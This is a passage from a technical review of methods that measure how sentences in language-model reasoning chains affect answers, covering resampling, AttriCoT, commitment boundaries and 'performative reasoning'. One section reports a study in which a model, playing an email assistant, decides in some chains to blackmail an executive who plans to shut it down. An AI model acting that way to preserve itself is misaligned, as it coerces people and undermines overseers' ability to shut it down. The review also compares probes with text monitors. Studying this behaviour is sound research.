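Here *A′<sub>i</sub>* is the answer after a replacement sentence, *A<sub>i</sub>* is the answer after the original sentence, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in the dataset, so about half of all replacements count as different. The proportion varies by sentence type and is lower for calculations, which usually come out the same again, than for plans, which have many alternatives. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations pass the filter.

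Thought Anchors uses the same continuations to measure how one sentence influences a later one. It compares how often a sentence similar to the later one appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, the model got 89 and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This remark raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would later write a sentence about rechecking every step.

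### Why planning sentences scored highest

Bogdan and colleagues mainly used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain. The 20 chains had 144 sentences on average, so scoring every sentence of a typical chain would take about 14,400 continuations.

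GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Plan generation (deciding what to do next) and uncertainty management (doubts and backtracking) had consistently higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, which together made up more than half of all sentences.

When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect instead. The two results are compatible. A calculation gives the model a number it didn't have, but once the model has a plan, it would nearly always do the same calculation anyway.

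R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems. However, the choice of problems probably favours planning sentences. If a model solves a problem about half the time, its success may well depend on the approach it picks. On an easy problem, where every reasonable plan leads to the right answer, a planning sentence should have near-zero counterfactual importance.

### Measuring and blocking attention between sentences

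Bogdan and colleagues also used attention weights to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They identified "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few sentences, using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

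Receiver heads mostly attended to planning, backtracking and self-checking sentences. This agrees only partly with the resampling results, which gave self-checking sentences low importance. Attention also depends on position, because a late sentence competes for attention with more earlier sentences but is closer to those that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, they disabled some of the model's 1,920 heads and measured its accuracy on 32 problems.

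| Heads disabled | Receiver heads | Other heads, mostly random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| 256 | 49% | 53% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

Only the difference at 512 heads is convincing, and by then the model has lost over a quarter of its attention heads. Receiver heads seem somewhat more important than other heads, but the model can do without many of them.

Attention weights alone don't establish cause, so the third method, attention suppression, intervenes on them. It blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. At each later token, the researchers compute the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block, then average its logarithm over the tokens in each later sentence. Because the text stays the same, this measures the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

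The two measures had an average correlation of 0.20 across the 20 chains, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.20 means the methods rank most pairs of sentences quite differently, so the agreement between categories is better evidence than the score of any one sentence.

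### The number with 19 bits

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first answered 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the number's leading zero doesn't count.

Sentence 12 expressed doubt, and sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the chain. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply after sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this effect at all, because the model still had to do the conversion.

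Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences the model wrote when it resampled from this point. Two led to the right answer, but one of those also proposed converting to decimal, so the similarity filter would probably exclude it. A third sentence, which began with the fact that 6 is 0110 in binary, led to the wrong answer, even though it seems the most direct way to find the missing zero.

In the original chain, the model calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal. Because this lies between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>, the model concluded that the number has 19 binary digits. This conflicted with its earlier answer, as it wrote in sentences 42 to 44. It then repeated the conversion and gave a possible explanation in sentence 66, that leading zeros don't count. Attention suppression showed strong links from sentence 12 to the conflict and to the explanation, and from the first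 calculation of 419,430 to the later check.

Bogdan and colleagues describe this as a self-correction pattern in which the model finds out why 20 was wrong. But sentence 71, five sentences after the supposed explanation, still contains the question of which answer is correct, and the model's continuations did not all reach the right answer until after sentence 73.

### AttriCoT's units and equations

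AttriCoT keeps the chain fixed and estimates how each part of it, or unit, depends on the earlier units. Wei and colleagues split the prompt into sentences or lines, and split the chain and final answer wherever the model left a blank line. If a chain has more than 100 units, they merge neighbouring ones.

They then set up a structural causal model, a system of equations that describes how each variable depends on the ones before it and what happens when someone changes one of them. For an output unit *y<sub>t</sub>*, the equation is

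$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{1}[x_s] + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{1}[y_\tau]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the analyst has removed it. The importance parameters α and β are the attribution scores of the prompt units *x<sub>s</sub>* and the earlier output units *y<sub>τ</sub>*, and γ is a constant. In practice, the method divides the log-probability by the number of tokens so that long units don't dominate.

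To estimate the parameters, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and force-decodes the rest. As with sentence ablation in CAGE, each pass covers all later units, so a prompt of 5 units and an output of 60 need 66 passes, including one for the original text. AttriCoT then fits the parameters to the measurements by linear regression, much as ContextCite does with random ablations.

With single removals, though, the regression does very little. A unit with *p* earlier units has *p* + 1 unknown parameters, and the removals supply exactly *p* + 1 different measurements. Without a penalty on the size of the scores, which Wei and colleagues left out of their experiments, the equations have an exact solution:

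$$\beta_{\tau,t} = \ell_t - \ell_t^{(-\tau)}$$

Here ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is the average log-probability per token of unit *t* given the full text, and the second term is the same average with unit *τ* removed from the text. The default version of AttriCoT is thus ordinary leave-one-out, applied to every unit of the output as well as the answer.

Like leave-one-out, it therefore handles repeated information poorly. Repetition is common in reasoning chains because models check their work. The chain about the hexadecimal number, for example, states the decimal value 419,430 several times, so removing one of those statements may change little.

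A larger version, AttriCoT-2x, adds an equal number of removals, each of two random units. It could in principle detect such duplicates, but 65 units form 2,080 pairs, so a random sample of 65 pairs will usually miss the one that matters. In the experiments, it improved the results by about 1 percent at most.

### Results on five datasets

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on elementary word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The reasoning chains came from Qwen3-8B and three models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model.

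For each output unit, they removed up to 20 percent of the earlier units, highest-scoring first, and plotted how far the output unit's log-probability fell. A larger area under this perturbation curve means the method identified more influential units.

AttriCoT was compared with a version of attention suppression that deletes the sentence instead of blocking attention to it. Language models were also asked to rank the earlier units by importance. The table shows how much larger AttriCoT's area was than the deletion method's, calculated from the published averages.

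| Dataset | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

AttriCoT did better almost everywhere except on the logic puzzles, where the two methods were nearly equal. The paper's introduction mentions improvements of up to 15 to 30 percent on GSM8K, which is more than the table shows. The table uses the stronger of two versions of the deletion method.

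The test also favours AttriCoT. Both methods delete the same units and differ only in what they measure afterwards. AttriCoT measures how much the probability of the unit the model wrote falls, which is exactly what the perturbation curve measures. The other method measures KL divergence, which also rises when a deletion makes that unit more probable. The comparison doesn't include resampling, the main method in *Thought Anchors*, so it provides no evidence about that method.

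Asking a model which steps influenced the answer was much less accurate. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's area was 1.4 to 2.3 times that of the best prompt, even though the prompted models included GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than the models that wrote the chains.

### Differences between models and domains

The scores were smaller on average in longer chains, where each unit has many predecessors. In all the models, a step's influence fell quickly over the next few steps and then levelled off, though it fell noticeably more slowly for Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles.

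The reasoning steps of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B became less influential towards the end of the chain on GSM8K, but more influential on MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. For the two Qwen3 models, the steps' influence decreased at the end on all three benchmarks.

Wei and colleagues also compared the average score of the prompt units with that of all earlier units. The prompt mattered a lot at the start of a chain and less as the model built on its own steps. Its relative influence then rose again and peaked between about 50 and 80 percent of the way through, with the peak coming later on harder problems. They think the model returns to the question to check a result it has just reached. This is plausible, but they haven't yet tested it. One test would be to check whether the peak coincides with verification sentences.

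### Two scores for the same four steps

Suppose a shop raises a price of 400 by 15 percent and then cuts the new price by 15 percent. A model has to find the final price and writes four steps before answering "391":

1. The changes may not cancel out, so I'll calculate them one at a time.
2. 400 × 1.15 = 460.
3. 15 percent of 460 is 69.
4. 460 − 69 = 391.

When the model keeps a given step, 98 percent of its continuations reach 391 and the rest reach 400. With the whole chain in its context, the model assigns "391" a probability of 0.99. All the figures are invented.

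| Step | Continuations reaching 391 after a replacement | Counterfactual importance | Probability of "391" after deletion | AttriCoT score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 98% | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 | 98% | 0 | 0.30 | 1.19 |

If the model replaces step 1, it often treats the two changes as cancelling out and answers 400. The counterfactual importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.98) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.02) ≈ 1.68. AttriCoT deletes step 1 but keeps the three calculations, so the answer stays just as probable and the score is zero.

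Step 4 has the opposite result. After the first three steps, the model will eventually do the subtraction whatever it writes next, so resampling gives the step no importance. But step 4 is the only place in the chain where 391 appears. Deleting it lowers the probability of the answer from 0.99 to 0.30, which gives an AttriCoT score of log(0.99/0.30) ≈ 1.19.

AttriCoT still measures some of the plan's influence. Deleting step 1 would probably make step 2 less likely, so the plan would get a score for its influence on step 2. The link from the plan to the answer is then spread over several entries in the table of scores, and someone who looks only at the answer's scores will miss it.

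Resampling is better for finding out why the model didn't answer 400, while AttriCoT is better for finding the text that the answer depended on directly. A high AttriCoT score doesn't mean that the model needed the reasoning, because it may have just copied the number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that this tendency can be strong. When Qwen 2.5-3B-Instruct was given its own correct reasoning steps with a wrong answer on the last line, it still tended to give that wrong answer.

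### Is edited reasoning too unnatural?

Perturbation tests are usually criticized because the altered text is unnatural, and this objection applies to reasoning chains too. Bogdan and colleagues concede that attention suppression has this problem, but argue that its results are still meaningful because they correlate with those from resampling. The average correlation is 0.20, which gives that argument only limited support.

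Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly in *Thought Branches*. They used a fictional scenario in which a model is a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. In some chains, the model decides to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might change this decision, such as an expression of doubt. Some were handwritten, some came from other chains, and some had been produced by the model when it was resampled at that point.

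The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and, for some types of sentence, stopped it completely. Studies that insert artificial sentences may therefore underestimate how much the chain matters. The three kinds of insertion differed less in their effect on the text right after them, where the plan changed in 67 percent of cases with resampled sentences and in 62 to 65 percent with the others.

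Models might also notice edits to their reasoning and change their behaviour. To test whether they notice, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four large open models that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models detected edits only slightly better than chance, and often no better. When told that a step was missing, they located the gap in less than 10 percent of cases. They were much better at finding an irrelevant sentence that the researchers had inserted, which they did in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases. This suggests that models rarely notice deletions, but a deletion may still change a model's probabilities even when the model can't report it.

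### Self-correction and steps that come back

Models also repair damaged reasoning, which makes important steps look unimportant. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates this with a problem in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The researchers change a reasoning step to say that she buys 7 and has 12. The model may continue with 12, point out the mistake and return to 8, or write 8 without comment. In the last two cases the answer is still 8, so a score based on the answer can't distinguish a step the model ignored from one it read and corrected.

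Such recoveries are common. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine reasoning models on problems all nine could solve. The edits included wrong steps, invented facts and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models still usually reached the right answer, though early edits lowered accuracy more. Irrelevant or misleading text could make a chain more than 200 percent longer, an effect that can't be seen in the final answer.

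Rewording can also affect the answer. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the chain up to a certain point, the models expressed less doubt and gave fewer correct answers. The similarity filter in *Thought Anchors* assumes that a reworded sentence has the same effect as the original, which may be a safe assumption for one sentence but evidently isn't for a whole chain.

Bogdan and colleagues left error correction for future work, and *Thought Branches* addresses it. If the model drops a sentence but writes something equivalent later, ordinary resampling underestimates the sentence's importance. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again wherever the content reappears, and define the sentence's resilience as the number of attempts it takes until the content no longer reappears. Their revised importance score uses only continuations in which the content never reappears.

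In the blackmail scenario, the original score was about the same for every type of sentence. With the revised score, planning sentences stood out, while sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003) and disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation sentences look more like rationalisations than causes, but caution that their method can't rule out self-preservation inside the model.

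The revised score creates a new problem because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose the removed sentence is a plan to send a threatening email. If no such plan reappears, the model has probably chosen to do something else, so few of the selected continuations will end in blackmail. The plan would then look decisive even if removing that particular sentence had little effect.

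Sometimes an answer depends on small influences from many steps rather than on one decisive step. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected 40 chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain and had the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often. Scoring one sentence at a time could easily miss an influence spread across many sentences.

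## Cutting the reasoning short: when the answer stops changing

Macar and colleagues found that a misleading hint usually moved the model gradually towards the hinted answer. But in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report that in maths, logic and science problems, a single sentence often takes the model from uncertainty to its final answer, well before the reasoning ends. They call this point the commitment boundary, and they call the text after it epiphenomenal reasoning because it seems to accompany the answer without affecting it.

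### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Gabriele Sarti, one of the researchers, also worked on PECoRe and MIRAGE. Like those methods, this one compares a model's predictions with and without context, which here is the reasoning chain. The researchers let the model finish its chain, then cut it after each sentence in turn. They add the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Therefore, the final answer is" to each shortened chain, so the model has to answer immediately. A chain of *n* sentences gives *n* + 1 answers, including one with no reasoning.

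For each cut they record a confidence *p<sub>i</sub>*, which is the probability of the answer's first token. The confidence without reasoning, *p*<sub>0</sub>, plays the part that the translation without earlier sentences plays in PECoRe, and *p<sub>n</sub>* is the confidence with the full chain. The cuts in between show where the change happens. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

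$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

A threshold halfway between the two extremes separates guesses from noise:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

If the confidence is 0.2 without reasoning and 0.9 with the full chain, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55. The model has a guess only when its confidence is above the threshold. That guess is either its final answer or a "mid-guess", a different answer that it later drops.

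The paper isn't consistent about which probability it records. The main text describes confidence in whatever answer the model gives at that point, while an appendix describes the probability of the final answer. This invented chain, which ends with the answer 72, shows why that matters:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Probability of that answer | Probability of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
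| 1 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The third column rises most at sentence 2, when the model becomes confident in the wrong number, and the last column rises most at sentence 3. Mid-guesses make sense only under the main text's definition, but the appendix's definition is better for locating the boundary.

Scalena and colleagues left out chains if the model was already right without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Sarti and colleagues similarly focused on translations that were correct only with context. Scalena and colleagues also dropped chains in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can. This overlap affected about 9 percent of chains on average, but 57 percent of one model's chains on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems.

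### Where the largest rise falls

The experiments used gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it from Google. Besides AIME 2025, the problems came from MATH-500, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond.

Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b chains on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

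The text before the boundary was part of the reasoning. On MATH-500, chains in which gpt-oss-20b tried out other answers averaged 688 tokens, while those that went straight to the final answer averaged 306. Separate chains for the same problem also shared most of their intermediate answers, which suggests that the forced answers reflect candidates the model was really considering.

The choice of chains affects these results. Each chain had to show a gain of at least 0.5, so a substantial rise must occur somewhere in it, but a single sentence need not produce most of that rise. The selection also excludes problems the model can solve without reasoning, which hides cases where the whole chain may be unnecessary.

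Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept those cases in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They also forced an answer after every sentence, but looked for the last time the answer changed instead of the largest rise in confidence. The table gives their results for gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, the setting that Scalena and colleagues used.

| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Reasoning tokens after the last change |
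|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50.3% | 2.9 | 35.7% |
| Problems with a numeric answer | 8.0% | 13.8 | 25.4% |
| Writing a search query | 88.4% | 0.2 | 15.5% |
| Choosing a tool | 93.0% | 0.3 | 49.6% |

The last column apparently covers only chains in which the answer changed at least once, since the average would otherwise be far higher for the last two tasks. On numeric problems, a quarter of the reasoning came after the last change. More of the text comes after the commitment boundary, between 32 and 57 percent for the same model. The datasets differ, but a gap in this direction would make sense if the answer sometimes still changes after the largest rise.

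Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 percent of queries overall, but this figure also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model changed its answer at least once in about 81 percent of numeric problems and in only 2 percent of the cases where it had to choose a tool.

The answer also does not always settle in one jump. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. They defined commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. The median commitment point was 49 percent of the way through the reasoning, close to the positions Scalena and colleagues found, but the model switched its preference 6.0 times on average before settling. Average confidence also rose gradually, although this is weaker evidence, because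 sudden jumps at different points in different chains would also produce a smooth average.

### Corrupting the numbers on either side

Truncation shows that the model can give its final answer without the rest of the chain, but not that it ignores the rest when it is there. Scalena and colleagues therefore altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME 2025, shifting each by 1 to 5, and forced the model to answer again. They either altered numbers after the boundary and kept the full chain, or altered numbers before it and deleted everything after it.

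| Text before the boundary | Text after the boundary | Original answer survives, 20% of numbers altered | Original answer survives, 50% of numbers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Altered | 95% | 72% |
| Altered | Deleted | 61% | 27% |
| Altered | Intact | not tested | not tested |

With no alterations, the text up to the boundary gave the original answer in every chain they kept.

Damage before the boundary clearly had a larger effect. But altering half of the numbers after the boundary still changed the answer in 28 percent of runs, even though the text that had been enough to produce that answer was intact. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that later steps have "little to no influence" on the output, since the model evidently uses them in some runs.

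Besides the location of the damage, the two conditions differ in whether the model has correct numbers to use. It can still rely on the earlier numbers when the later ones are wrong, but it has no later text to correct the earlier numbers when those are wrong. The untested combination in the last row would separate these effects. If the model often recovered the correct answer from intact later text, much of the difference between 95 and 61 percent would come from having a second copy of the information, not from the special role of the early steps.

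For the same reason, deleting a step that only confirms the result may change nothing, although that step could still have caught a mistake.

The number test comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, who designed their score with this problem in mind. They alter the numbers in one step *s* and measure the change in the probability of the final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps also altered:

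$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

Suppose that altering a verification step lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The step's True-Thinking Score (TTS) is (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. A test that used only the intact chain would have scored it 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues found that influential and nearly irrelevant steps alternate within a chain, and that later steps are more influential on average. This pattern doesn't fit a simple division into useful reasoning followed by useless steps. However, their method forces an answer immediately after each step, which can hide the influence of early steps, as Bogdan and colleagues found.

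The commitment boundary has the same weakness. In the example of the price that rises and falls by 15 percent, the plan in step 1 largely determines the answer, but the largest rise in confidence would probably come at one of the calculations. The boundary marks when the answer becomes available, which may be long after the step that determined it.

### Stopping at the boundary

If the rest of the chain is unnecessary, a system could save computation by stopping there. Truncation can't find that point during generation, because it requires the finished chain and a forced answer for every sentence. Scalena and colleagues instead trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's hidden states. At the end of each sentence, the probe uses the current state and those of recent sentences to predict whether the model has no guess, a mid-guess or its final answer. The system stops when the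 probe predicts a final answer twice in a row.

They trained the probes on MATH-500 and tested them on other problems from that set and on the three other datasets. Any ranges in the table are over those three datasets.

| Model | Dataset | Stopped too early | Never stopped | Median share of chain saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Others | 3–20% | 0% | 6–35% |
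| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 2% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | Others | 0–21% | 0–2% | 13–55% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | MATH-500 | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | Others | 0% | 1–2% | 40–44% |

The gemma results are odd because the probe made far more errors on the kind of problem it was trained on. An appendix gives a much better result for the best gemma probe on MATH-500, with 5 percent stopping early and no misses. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

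Scalena and colleagues also report detection rates, most of them above 90 percent, but these seem to count any stop after the boundary, however late. The paper defines detection as firing at the boundary or shortly after it, yet in the appendix the detection and early-stopping rates add up to almost exactly 100 percent whenever there are no misses. The probes fired at the exact boundary sentence in at most 27 percent of chains.

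The accuracy figures in the main text are for gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, stopping at the first predicted final answer saved 39 percent of the reasoning tokens but kept only 89 percent of the full chain's accuracy, which would lower it from 80 to about 71 percent. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26 percent of the tokens and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. Cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length did much worse, lowering accuracy to 57 percent.

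Stopping early worked poorly on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent for a saving of only 6 percent. Scalena and colleagues report savings of up to 55 percent with "negligible impact" on performance in the abstract, but 35 percent with minimal loss in the conclusion. They warn against stopping early where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

The savings may also be smaller outside the experiment. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer after the end-of-reasoning marker is inserted. The models wrote more of this extra text when stopping early had saved more tokens. Scalena and colleagues largely avoid the problem by supplying the start of the answer themselves and limiting the answer to 64 tokens. A system that has to write a full explanation for a user can't do this as easily.

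### Performative reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied a related question at about the same time in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). They call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. They tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on multiple-choice questions.

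They predicted the final answer from each partial chain in three ways, using a probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and reported whether it already indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the answer much earlier in the chain than the monitor can, the model's internal states contain information about the answer that the text does not yet reveal.

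Performative and epiphenomenal reasoning cover different parts of the chain. Suppose a model settles on option B in sentence 3, first writes that B is correct in sentence 10, and continues checking until sentence 20. The reasoning is performative up to sentence 10, when the text first matches the model's internal state. If nothing after sentence 3 affects the answer, the reasoning is epiphenomenal from sentence 4 to the end.

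On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227 respectively.

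Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on problem difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues consider the model family more important for epiphenomenal reasoning. The choice of questions may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could answer without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found the largest gap on those problems.

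The two groups also seem to disagree about words such as "wait". Scalena and colleagues found these words about as often after the boundary as before it, and take this as a sign that the model's doubts after the boundary aren't real. Boppana and colleagues compared whole chains and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed direction or reconsidered in 2.0 percent of steps in chains where the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. Both results can be true, because a model may express more doubt on questions it finds difficult and still express it at the wrong moments. Boppana and colleagues also found no consistent link between the timing of these remarks and shifts in the probe's prediction.

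Their probes also allowed early stopping, which kept 97 percent of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy while using 68 percent fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50 percent fewer on GPQA-Diamond. But the model's answer can still change after the probe reaches high confidence. In a question about Python, the probe rose to 90 percent confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. The model then identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

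### Larger models and hidden reasoning

Larger models still seem to produce unnecessary steps. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters on MATH problems and found that steps scoring 0.005 or less made up nearly 60 percent of the total for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron's accuracy. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, by contrast, Boppana and colleagues found that the smaller models' text matched their internal predictions more closely on MMLU-Redux, probably because they needed the reasoning to reach an answer.

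All these models are open, so researchers can read the full chain, cut it anywhere and examine the hidden states. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't show the full reasoning, and outsiders can't train probes without the hidden states.

The starting point, an answer without reasoning, is not always available. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six models through online services with questions about images. When the prompt called for a direct answer, the models with documented settings still used hidden reasoning tokens in 52 to 100 percent of queries, depending on the model and the question set. The lowest reasoning setting removed these tokens almost entirely for GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Opus 5.5 still used them in 22.8 percent of calls on one question set, and Gemini 4 Argon rejected the setting. When a model still uses hidden reasoning, its no-reasoning confidence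 *p*<sub>0</sub> may already include the effect of that reasoning.
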